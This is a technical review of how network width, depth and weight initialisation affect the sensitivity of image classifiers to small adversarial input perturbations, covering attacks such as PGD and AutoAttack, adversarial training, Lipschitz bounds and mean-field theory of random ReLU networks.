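# Width, depth and initialisation in deep networks: how they affect robustness to input perturbations

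## What is varied and how sensitivity is measured

A neural network's robustness is how little its output changes when its input changes slightly. Image classifiers are often not very robust. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. They then shifted the pixels by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, in directions that mislead the network, and accuracy fell to 6.4%. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples. In colour photographs, the change can be too small for a person to see.

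Three choices made before training affect this sensitivity: the number of units in each layer (width), the number of layers (depth), and the size of the random starting weights (initialisation). Published findings conflict on all three, and much of the disagreement arises because studies measure different quantities in networks trained in different ways.

### The network

Most of the theory concerns the fully connected ReLU network. Its input x is a list of d numbers. For the colour images of CIFAR-10, another standard collection with ten classes, d is 3,072 (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each). Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, write the network, apart from a constant scaling factor, as

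$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_l = \phi(W_l h_{l-1}) \ \text{ for } l = 1,\dots,L-1, \qquad f(x) = W_L h_{L-1}.$$

Each $W_l$ is a weight matrix. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$, sets each negative entry to zero. The last matrix produces one score, or logit, per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

The width m is the number of entries in each hidden vector $h_l$. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, though some papers define depth as the number of hidden layers, which is L − 1. The entries of each $W_l$ are initially drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the initialisation scheme sets its variance $\beta_l^2$. He initialisation uses a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. LeCun initialisation uses half that, and the difference compounds from layer to layer.

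Width and depth add parameters at different rates. With o classes, the network has $md + (L-2)m^2 + om$ weights. For CIFAR-10, a network with width m = 1,024 and depth L = 4 has about 5.3 million weights and 50,000 training images, so it is heavily over-parameterised (it has many more parameters than training examples). Doubling the depth increases the count to 9.4 million, while doubling the width instead increases it to 14.7 million. A comparison of a "large" network with a "small" one is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they differ in width or depth.

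Networks for images usually have convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Each filter produces one channel, a map of its responses, and the width of a layer is its number of channels. Most deep image networks also consist of residual blocks. A residual block takes an input h and computes h + g(h), where g is a short stack of layers, so h also passes straight through to the next block. In a WideResNet, which recurs in experiments on width, the blocks form three stages, and a widening factor multiplies the number of channels in each stage. A factor of 10 gives 160, 320 and 640 channels, and WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and a widening factor of 10.

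### Perturbations and attacks

The size of a perturbation δ can be measured by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. To test robustness, an experimenter fixes a radius ε and allows every perturbation up to that size. For colour images, the usual choice is an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Pixel intensities run from 0 to 255, so each colour value may change by at most eight steps, about 3% of the range.

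Radii measured in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are not interchangeable. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.031 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. This matters when comparing theorems, which mostly use ℓ2, with image experiments, which mostly use ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ radius also has a natural upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may move each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, which no classifier can identify.

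An attack searches the allowed region for a perturbation that changes the predicted class. The cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes the gradient of the loss ℓ (the training error on the image) with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same in many small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(x^t, y)\right).$$

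Here y is the correct label and η is the step size. The projection Π returns the image to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it does this by clipping each pixel. The attack often starts from a random point inside the region.

A successful attack proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, but a failed attack does not prove that it is robust there, since a better search might have succeeded. A detail of the attack's settings, such as the step size, can therefore make a network look more robust than it is. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) used 20 PGD steps of size 0.007 because they found the step size of 0.003 in earlier papers less effective.

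Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the need for experimenters to choose such settings. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that adapt their own step size and maximise different losses, FAB, and Square Attack, which queries the network without using its gradients. They ran it on over 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy under attack was lower than originally reported, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%. AutoAttack became a common benchmark, but its result is still an estimate. The RobustBench leaderboard, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it, lists the best known accuracy of each defence beside the AutoAttack figure. PGD is also still used. *Adversarial robustness through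 Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, reports results for FGSM, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training

The most successful empirical defence trains the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem over the weights θ:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

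The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images it finds. In practice, the program runs a few PGD steps on each batch of images (seven in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments), then updates the weights using the perturbed images as training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

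Wu and colleagues use a more general objective that separates two aims:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ell(\theta,x_i,y_i) + \lambda \max_{\|\hat x_i - x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\big(\ell(\theta,\hat x_i,y_i) - \ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the loss on clean images, and the second penalises any rise in that loss under attack. The regularisation weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, leaving the min-max problem above. TRADES, a widely used variant, replaces the difference of losses with a measure of how far the attack moves the predicted probabilities. λ matters for the dispute about width because researchers often tuned it on a small network and then reused it on a wide one.

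### Lazy training and feature learning

A theorem about a trained network has to describe where training takes the weights, which is easiest when they hardly move. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, compare a network with initial weights $w_0$ to its linear approximation $f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$, which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in x. They call training lazy when the network and this approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops, and they argue that this results from scale. If the initial output is zero and the output is multiplied by a large constant α, the weights need to move only by order 1/α to fit the labels, and the gradient $\nabla_w f$ hardly changes over so short a distance. A larger initial variance can have the same effect if the initial output stays bounded, and so can large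 width under the usual normalisations. Lazy networks can then be analysed with the mathematics of linear models, mostly through the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

In feature learning, or non-lazy training, the weights move far enough to change what the hidden units respond to. Zhu and colleagues distinguish it from lazy training by dividing the distance that the weight matrices have moved by their initial size. A ratio near zero indicates lazy training. Feature learning is much harder to analyse, and most theorems about it cover networks of no more than two layers, but it seems closer to what makes networks useful. When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional networks into the lazy regime, performance dropped, and they thought lazy training was unlikely to explain the many successes of deep learning. A robustness theorem for lazy networks may therefore be correct but describe a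 kind of training that practitioners would rather avoid.

### The measures

The basic measure of sensitivity is the input gradient, $\nabla_x f(x)$, which is the rate at which a score changes as each input value changes. A very small perturbation δ changes the score by about $\nabla_x f(x)\cdot\delta$. To this approximation, the largest change within radius ε is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_q$, where q pairs with the norm p of the perturbation through 1/p + 1/q = 1. The gradient norm is its ordinary length for ℓ2 perturbations and the sum of its absolute entries for ℓ∞ perturbations. If all 3,072 entries of a gradient equal 0.01, an ℓ2 perturbation of size 8/255 can change the score by 0.017, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of the same size can change it by 0.96. Imperceptible changes to the input can have a large effect because many tiny effects add up. Sensitivity can also be measured with the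 gradient of the loss instead of the score, which is what attacks use.

The gradient describes a single point. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}_p(f) = \sup_{x\neq x'} \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|_p}.$$

The local Lipschitz constant considers only inputs within ε of a given x, and equals the largest gradient norm in that region. No perturbation of size ε can move the output by more than ε times the constant, so a small constant guarantees a small change. But the global constant may come from a pair of inputs unlike any in the data. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* that computing it exactly is also NP-hard. Experimenters therefore use bounds or approximations. Wu and colleagues, for example, approximate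 the local constant of the loss by the largest gradient found during ten attack steps, which can underestimate the constant but never overestimate it. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, also study a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights, which matters for how hard a network is to train but not for its sensitivity to perturbed images.

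Average sensitivity replaces the worst case with a typical one. Zhu and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\hat x,W}\left\|\nabla_x f(x;W)^\top (x-\hat x)\right\|_2,$$

where $\hat x$ is a uniformly random point in the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, and the average also runs over the random weights. (For non-lazy training they drop the average over weights.) No attacker appears in this formula. The gap is large: for a single score in 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation moves the output on average by about a seventieth of what the worst perturbation of the same ℓ2 size would, to first order. Zhu and colleagues defend the choice on the ground that a worst-case constant cannot describe how a network behaves across a whole dataset. That is fair, but a low average sensitivity is not evidence that the network would survive PGD.

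The remaining measures look at predicted classes instead of scores. Write c(x) for the class that the network predicts. The stable fraction is the share of inputs whose class no allowed perturbation changes:

$$\Pr_x\big[\,c(\hat x)=c(x)\ \text{ for all } \|\hat x-x\|\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs with $c(x)=y$. Robust accuracy is the share with $c(\hat x)=y$ for every allowed $\hat x$. Both robust accuracy and the stable fraction are estimated using attacks, which can miss perturbations that would succeed, so the estimates tend to be too high.

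Class stability does away with the fixed radius. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, define it as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that receives another class:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\inf\{\|x-z\|_2 : c(z)\neq c(x)\}\big].$$

Class stability is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, estimated by attacking each image at increasing radii until the prediction flips. It equals the area under the curve of the stable fraction plotted against the ℓ2 radius. Because it is an average, it doesn't show how the distances vary between inputs. A classifier with every input at distance 1 from the boundary has the same class stability as one with half its inputs at 0.1 and half at 1.9, but at radius 0.5 the stable fraction is 100% for the first and 50% for the second.

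### How the measures come apart

Multiplying all of a trained network's outputs by 10 changes no prediction, because the highest score remains the highest, but it makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger. von Berg and colleagues therefore argue that the Lipschitz constant of the scores alone gives no information about where the decision boundary lies. For two classes, with a score g whose sign gives the class, they instead average |g(x)|/Lip(g), which they call normalised co-stability. Moving x by a distance r changes g by at most Lip(g) times r, so this ratio is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary. Multiplying g by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged.

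The scale of a network's output scores can also make an attack less effective. Larger scores mean higher confidence, and as confidence in the correct class approaches 100%, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 defence where the computed gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the scores by a constant changed none of the network's decisions but made the estimate of its robustness far more accurate. For this reason, one of AutoAttack's two PGD variants uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

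A network that answers "cat" for every picture has zero sensitivity and a stable fraction of 100%, but it is useless as a classifier. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up predicting one fixed class for every input, even though the same networks could learn accurate classifiers from clean images.

| Measure | Better when | All outputs times 10 | Always "cat", on CIFAR-10 |
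|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of a score | lower | 10 times larger | 0 |
| Lipschitz constant, global or local | lower | 10 times larger | 0 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 10 times larger | 0 |
| Stable fraction | higher | unchanged | 100% |
| Class stability | higher | unchanged | infinite |
| Clean accuracy | higher | unchanged | 10% |
| Robust accuracy | higher | unchanged | 10% |

Wu and colleagues draw the useful consequence. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if it is both correct and stable:

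$$\{\text{robust}\} = \{\text{correct}\} \cap \{\text{stable}\}.$$

In one of their wide networks, 84.9% of the test images were correctly classified, 67.3% were stable and 54.2% were both. Given only the first two figures, the share that were both could have been anywhere from 52.2% to 67.3%. They argue that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and the stable fraction, and that robust accuracy results from the two. Changing the architecture can improve one and worsen the other, so a rise in robust accuracy does not show that predictions have become more stable.

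Confusingly, two papers use "perturbation stability" in opposite senses. Zhu and colleagues use it to mean average sensitivity, where lower is better, while Wu and colleagues use it to mean the stable fraction, where higher is better. Both groups write that it decreases with width, though Zhu and colleagues say this happens only past a certain width. The decrease means that networks become more robust in Zhu and colleagues' paper but less robust in Wu and colleagues'.

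### The disagreement

Wu and colleagues derive a bound on the local Lipschitz constant that grows with the square root of the width, and conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable. Von Berg and colleagues prove that a classifier which fits n noisy examples in d dimensions can have high class stability only if it has on the order of nd parameters. Zhu and colleagues find both effects in lazy training, where increasing width first reduces robustness and then improves it. Results on depth differ even more. Soleymani and colleagues construct networks with batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations across a batch of inputs) whose input Lipschitz constant grows exponentially with depth, even though no weight matrix stretches its input. Zhu and colleagues' bound on average sensitivity increases polynomially with depth under He initialisation and decreases exponentially under LeCun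 initialisation. For wide random ReLU networks without bias terms, Dirksen and colleagues show that the global Lipschitz constant grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the depth. These results can all be true, because Soleymani and colleagues choose the worst possible weights, Dirksen and colleagues draw them at random, and the formulas of Wu and of Zhu are upper bounds, so the actual values may be smaller.

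## How random starting weights pass on a small perturbation

Before training, a network's sensitivity depends only on its layout and the random draw of its weights, so researchers can calculate the effects of width, depth and weight variance almost exactly. Training starts from this state, and lazy training stays close to it.

### One layer, then many

Take a ReLU layer with m units and an input h, and give its weights a Gaussian distribution with variance β². Before the ReLU, each unit holds a weighted sum of the entries of h, which is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance β²‖h‖². The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and by symmetry this removes half of the expected square. Adding up the m units gives

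$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(Wh)\|_2^2 = \frac{m\beta^2}{2}\,\|h\|_2^2.$$

If the layer also has m inputs, the factor is 1 under He initialisation (β² = 2/m) and 1/2 under LeCun initialisation (β² = 1/m).

A small perturbation u of h grows or shrinks by the same expected factor as the signal. It changes the weighted sum of a unit with weights w by w·u, and the unit passes on this change only if it is active, meaning that w·h is positive. Reversing the sign of w switches the unit on or off but does not change (w·u)², so on average exactly half of the squared change gets through, whatever the angle between u and h.

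Two layers need separate treatment. The first has d inputs instead of m, which adds a factor of m/d under both schemes, and the last has no ReLU. Multiplying the factors for a He network gives, for each score $f_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,f_k(x)^2 = \frac{2}{d}\,\|x\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x f_k(x)\|_2^2 = 2.$$

Neither width nor depth appears. Under LeCun initialisation both quantities are smaller by a factor of $2^L$.

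Zhu and colleagues also consider a third scheme, which they take from Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2019) and call NTK initialisation. The weights have variance 2/m in every hidden layer, including the first, and 1/o in the output layer, where o is the number of classes. Every layer then preserves the expected squared length, from the input to the vector of scores. *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) uses the same variance in the hidden layers for this reason when bounding the Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

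| Scheme | Variance in first, middle and last layers | Expected squared gradient norm of a score | Typical norm for CIFAR-10 at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 2/d, 2/m, 2/m | 2 | 1.41 |
| LeCun | 1/d, 1/m, 1/m | $2^{1-L}$ | 0.044 |
| NTK | 2/m, 2/m, 1/o | d/o | 17.5 |

The last column is the square root of the expected square. If we consider only gradients, the LeCun network looks about thirty times more robust than the He network, and the NTK network looks about twelve times less robust than the He network.

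### Why He and LeCun networks make the same predictions

The difference between these gradients is only a difference of scale. For any positive constant c, the ReLU satisfies φ(cz) = cφ(z), so a constant factor in the weights of one layer passes through to the output. LeCun weights are He weights divided by √2. With the same random draws in all L layers and no biases (constants added to each unit's weighted sum), it follows that

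$$f_{\text{LeCun}}(x) = 2^{-L/2}\, f_{\text{He}}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

At a depth of 20, the LeCun network is the He network with its scores divided by 1,024. Its gradient, Lipschitz constant and average sensitivity are therefore 1,024 times smaller, but the two untrained networks make the same predictions, and every input is the same distance from the decision boundary in both. The NTK network is also a rescaled He network, with its scores multiplied by $\sqrt{d/(2o)}$.

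Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that rescaling all the weights does change the cross-entropy loss, and therefore any damage measured by that loss.

Much of the dispute about depth depends on this identity. Substituting the two sets of variances into Zhu and colleagues' general bound on average sensitivity, and keeping the constants, gives a LeCun bound that is exactly $2^{-L/2}$ times the He bound. The whole exponential benefit of depth under LeCun initialisation therefore comes from the change of scale, which doesn't make any prediction more robust before training. Their theorem, however, covers networks after lazy training, where they claim that depth still helps. The identity can't settle that claim, because training pushes both networks' outputs towards the same labels and so may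 not preserve the ratio between them.

The identity also requires zero biases, which standard He initialisation uses. It would fail with random biases of a fixed size, because they would not shrink along with the weights.

### The angle between two inputs

The gradient describes perturbations too small to switch any unit on or off. For two inputs further apart, some units are active for one input and not for the other, and the angle between the inputs changes from layer to layer. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between two inputs of equal length. After one very wide random ReLU layer without biases, the cosine is

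$$\rho' = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)}{\pi}.$$

This is a special case of a formula that *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (Poole, Lahiri and colleagues, 2016) derives for general activation functions. At each unit, the two inputs produce two Gaussian sums with correlation ρ. The cosine of the angle between the layer's two outputs is the average product of the sums' positive parts, divided by the average square of one positive part. The weight variance scales both averages by the same factor, which cancels, so networks with He and LeCun initialisation have the same angles at every layer.

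Starting from ρ = 0.5, the map gives:

| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Angle | 60° | 52° | 47° | 42° | 39° | 36° |

The inputs keep converging, but more and more slowly. A small angle θ between them, in radians, shrinks by only about θ²/(3π) per layer, so they are still about 5° apart after 100 layers. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) describes how, as depth grows, the network approaches a random constant function, which sends all inputs to the same output.

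This is consistent with the finding that the gradient of a He network does not shrink with depth. Among inputs of equal length, a deep He network's output is nearly flat over long distances but as steep as ever over very short ones. The slope keeps changing direction as units switch on and off, so the output's rises and falls largely cancel over long distances.

Predictions also depend on what the network does to inputs that are far apart. Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of one score. If the last hidden vectors of two inputs form an angle θ, Gaussian output weights give the inputs different classes with probability θ/π. For inputs that start 60° apart, this probability is 33% with no hidden layers, 20% after five and below 3% after 100. Depth therefore makes an untrained network's predictions more stable, but it does so by making the network more likely to give all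 inputs the same class. *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training Performance* (2023) predicts the angle between inputs at the output of an untrained network from its layer widths, and compares it with results after training. Networks with very small predicted angles tended to perform worse and to train less consistently.

### Order and chaos

Poole and colleagues' theory covers other activation functions and random biases. They give each weight a variance of $\sigma_w^2/m$ and each bias a variance of $\sigma_b^2$, and follow inputs through layers so wide that random fluctuations average out. (Physicists call this a mean-field theory.) The length of the signal usually settles at a fixed value after a few layers. At that length, each layer multiplies the squared norm of a small random perturbation by

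$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\phi'(z)^2\right],$$

where φ' is the slope of the activation function and z is the Gaussian input to a unit. If $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase and nearby inputs converge. If it is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase and they separate.

To test the theory, Poole and colleagues simulated networks of 1,000 units per layer with the tanh activation, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Lengths settled within about four layers and correlations within about twenty. With small weights, all inputs converged to the same point. With larger weights, pairs of inputs settled at a fixed correlation below 1, and with the largest weights they approached right angles to each other. Poole and colleagues also passed a circle of inputs through the networks. In the chaotic phase, its image became more and more tangled, with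 a curvature that grew exponentially with depth but not with width, so depth does make the output of such a network more sensitive.

In a ReLU network, half of the units have slope 1 and the rest have slope 0, so $\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2/2$. He initialisation ($\sigma_w^2 = 2$) gives $\chi_1 = 1$, the boundary between the phases, and LeCun initialisation ($\sigma_w^2 = 1$) gives $\chi_1 = 1/2$. Without biases, the choice between them doesn't affect predictions, because LeCun initialisation shrinks the signal at the same rate as the perturbation.

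The weight variance does matter when the biases are random. Each LeCun layer halves the squared length of the signal and then adds $\sigma_b^2$ per unit, so the signal levels off at $2\sigma_b^2$ per unit while the squared perturbation keeps halving. After ten layers, the squared perturbation is about a thousandth of its original size. This LeCun network is therefore insensitive relative to its output, but only because the output depends mostly on the biases rather than the input. If $\sigma_w^2$ is above 2, the signal grows until the biases no longer matter, and the angle map again draws inputs together. A ReLU network therefore lacks the phase found in tanh networks where inputs settle at a fixed, nonzero angle.

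Low sensitivity at initialisation also makes training harder. Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) extended the theory to the gradients used in training. The survey *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) summarises this work as showing that deep networks train well only at or near the boundary between the phases. A deep network initialised far into the ordered phase to make it less sensitive may be impossible to train.

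### Fluctuations at finite width

In a layer of finite width, the factor that multiplies the squared norm of a perturbation is itself random. Under He initialisation it is

$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\, g_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $b_i$ is 1 if unit i is active and 0 otherwise. The mean is 1. The variance is $\frac{4}{m}\left(\frac{3}{2}-\frac{1}{4}\right) = \frac{5}{m}$, since $b_i g_i^4$ has mean 3/2 and $b_i g_i^2$ has mean 1/2. A wide layer thus has a factor close to 1, but a deep network multiplies many such factors together, and their deviations accumulate.

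Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove what the product looks like. They first show that each unit's on-off state can stand in for a fair coin flip, independent of the weights, without changing the distribution of the squared norms. The logarithm of the product then becomes approximately Gaussian as width and depth grow together. After L − 1 ReLU layers of width m, with the average growth divided out,

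$$\log(\text{squared norm}) \approx \mathcal{N}\left(-\frac{v}{2},\, v\right), \qquad v = \frac{5(L-1)}{m}.$$

For the network with m = 1,024 and L = 4, v is about 0.015, and the norm of a perturbation typically varies by about 6% from one draw of the weights to another. For 100 ReLU layers of only 100 units each, v is 5. The expected squared norm is still 1, but its median is 0.08, and it exceeds 7 in about one draw in 44. The norm itself has a mean of 0.54 and a median of 0.29. Many of these networks shrink the perturbation almost to zero, while a few amplify it strongly. When networks are very deep and narrow, average sensitivity, which in lazy training is an average over the random weights, can therefore differ greatly from the sensitivity of a typical network.

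Mean-field theory leaves out these fluctuations because it takes the width to infinity while the depth stays fixed. At a fixed width, the typical perturbation vanishes as depth increases, even though its expected square does not. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, finds that the ratio of depth to width acts as an effective depth for a much broader class of activation functions, so doubling both depth and width leaves the relative fluctuations roughly unchanged.

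If the widths differ, the sum of their reciprocals replaces the ratio, so a single narrow layer can contribute more than many wide ones. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, compared this sum with the number of passes through the training data that networks needed to reach 20% accuracy, averaged over 100 runs. He concludes that early training is very slow when the sum is too large. Widening the layers therefore makes a random network's sensitivity more predictable but does not change the expected square of that sensitivity.

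### Input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find that the number of input values, d, does affect robustness at initialisation. Under He initialisation, the expected squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient is fixed and spread over d coordinates, so each coordinate's size is typically proportional to 1/√d. The gradient's ℓ1 norm, which determines the effect of an ℓ∞ attack, sums the sizes of these d coordinates and therefore grows as √d. For ℓ2 attacks, the gradient norm stays constant, but the attack radius must grow as √d to allow the same change per pixel. The damage therefore grows as √d in both cases.

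Unlike the difference between He and LeCun initialisation, this effect remains after dividing by the size of the output. Suppose a random network again decides by the sign of one score, and an attacker changes every pixel by a fraction κ of its typical magnitude. If the gradient coordinates are roughly Gaussian, the score changes by about κ√(2d/π) times its typical size, where d is the number of input values. A change of 2.3% per pixel is enough to cancel a typical score for a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.3% is enough for a 256×256 image.

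Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the result for ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers in any order. The derivative of a score with respect to a pixel is a sum over all paths between them, where each path on which every unit is active contributes the product of its weights. Because the weights are independent with mean zero, the cross terms vanish from the expected square of this sum. For each path, a unit with k inputs then contributes a factor of 2/k from the weight variance and 1/2 from the chance that the unit is active, which multiply to 1/k. This is also the probability of picking one of the k inputs at random, so each path's contribution equals the probability that a random walk backwards from the score follows that path. The walk always ends at a pixel, so the expected squared derivatives add up to 1 over all pixels, whatever the layout of the network. By symmetry,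 each of the d pixels has an expected squared derivative of 1/d.

The proof assumes He-scaled weights that are independent between layers and uncorrelated within a unit. It also assumes that each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights, which Hanin and Nica's coin-flip argument justifies for fully connected networks. All pixels must have equivalent sets of paths to the output, which is true of convolutional networks except near the image borders. The theorem does not cover residual networks.

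Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, is an exception, because its fixed weights are smaller than He weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate that if only average pooling shrinks the image, the dependence on d disappears. They trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each type of pooling. Those with average pooling were more robust than those with max pooling or strided convolutions (which skip positions), at nearly the same accuracy. But they were less robust than predicted, and after training their gradients were about ten times larger than at initialisation.

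Training breaks all of the proof's assumptions about the weights, so the main experiment tests whether the conclusion still holds for trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds dimensions but no information. They then trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, and so vulnerability to PGD rose. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and the gap grew in proportion to √d. They suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients may revert towards those it had at initialisation.

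Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that the effect survives training in general. They argue that the initial analysis held after training because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks used batch normalisation. When they replaced it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the link between vulnerability and input dimension disappeared. They also found that batch normalisation reduced robustness by itself. On CIFAR-10, a network with eight weight layers kept 52.9% accuracy under an ℓ∞ PGD attack without batch normalisation and 35.7% with it.

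The reply shows that the √d growth after training is not inevitable, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns untrained networks. The experiment removed batch normalisation and added weight decay at the same time. Weight decay is a form of regularisation, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had already found that regularising the gradients weakens the effect. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the change came from removing batch normalisation.

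Later experiments mostly confirm that larger images are easier to attack, but they don't settle why. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images from three datasets and found that robustness generally fell as they grew, although very small images were also less robust under all but one of the attacks. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) attributes the trend to the data. It rescaled photographs of dogs and churches to between 64 and 320 pixels per side. Vulnerability rose with size, while the estimated number of dimensions in which the images really vary hardly changed. The networks were ResNet-18s, which normally contain both residual connections and batch normalisation, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover them and Galloway and colleagues' objection applies. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and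 colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found the same trend across a range of architectures, including some designed for robustness. They also found that each class of images occupies a rapidly shrinking share of the input space as resolution rises, which contradicts the usual assumption of theories that explain vulnerability by high-dimensional geometry alone. They leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

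## Worst-case sensitivity of networks with random weights

The formulas given so far for random networks describe a typical perturbation, or the gradient at one fixed input. An attacker picks the worst perturbation, and the global Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity to the worst perturbation at the worst input. The simplest bound on this constant grows exponentially with depth, but the true value barely grows.

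### The product of layer norms

The spectral norm of a weight matrix, $\|W\|$, is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so layer l can enlarge a perturbation by at most $\|W_l\|$, and the whole network by at most the product of these norms. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, work out the product for Gaussian weights. A random matrix with n inputs, m outputs and weights of standard deviation β has an expected spectral norm of at most β(√n + √m). The layers are independent, so the expectations multiply:

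$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Lip}_2(f) \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \beta_l\left(\sqrt{m_{l-1}} + \sqrt{m_l}\right),$$

where $m_0 = d$ and $m_l$ is the number of outputs of layer l. A hidden layer with m inputs and m units contributes 2β√m, which is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 under He initialisation and 2 under LeCun initialisation. For CIFAR-10 inputs, a width of 1,024 and a single score, the He bound is about 13,000 at depth 10 and 440 million at depth 20. The gradient at a typical input has a norm of about 1.4 at both depths.

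Each hidden layer thus adds a factor of 2√2 that doesn't apply to a typical perturbation. Most of this factor comes from assuming that the perturbation lines up with each layer's most sensitive direction. The layer's weights stretch that direction by 2√2 but a typical vector by only √2, and a perturbation leaving one layer isn't expected to point in the most sensitive direction of the next. The ReLU accounts for the rest because it removes half of the squared length on average.

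Huang and colleagues conclude from the bound that wider and deeper networks are less robust. The conclusion about width holds only if β is fixed. He and LeCun initialisation both reduce β in proportion to 1/√m, so the width cancels. The conclusion about depth is harder to support because an upper bound only limits how sensitive a network can be, and a network can have a loose upper bound without being sensitive at all. In a network with one input, two hidden layers of one unit each and no biases, the first unit's output is never negative. If the second weight is negative, as it is half the time with random weights, the second unit always outputs zero, and so does the network, however large the product of the three weights.

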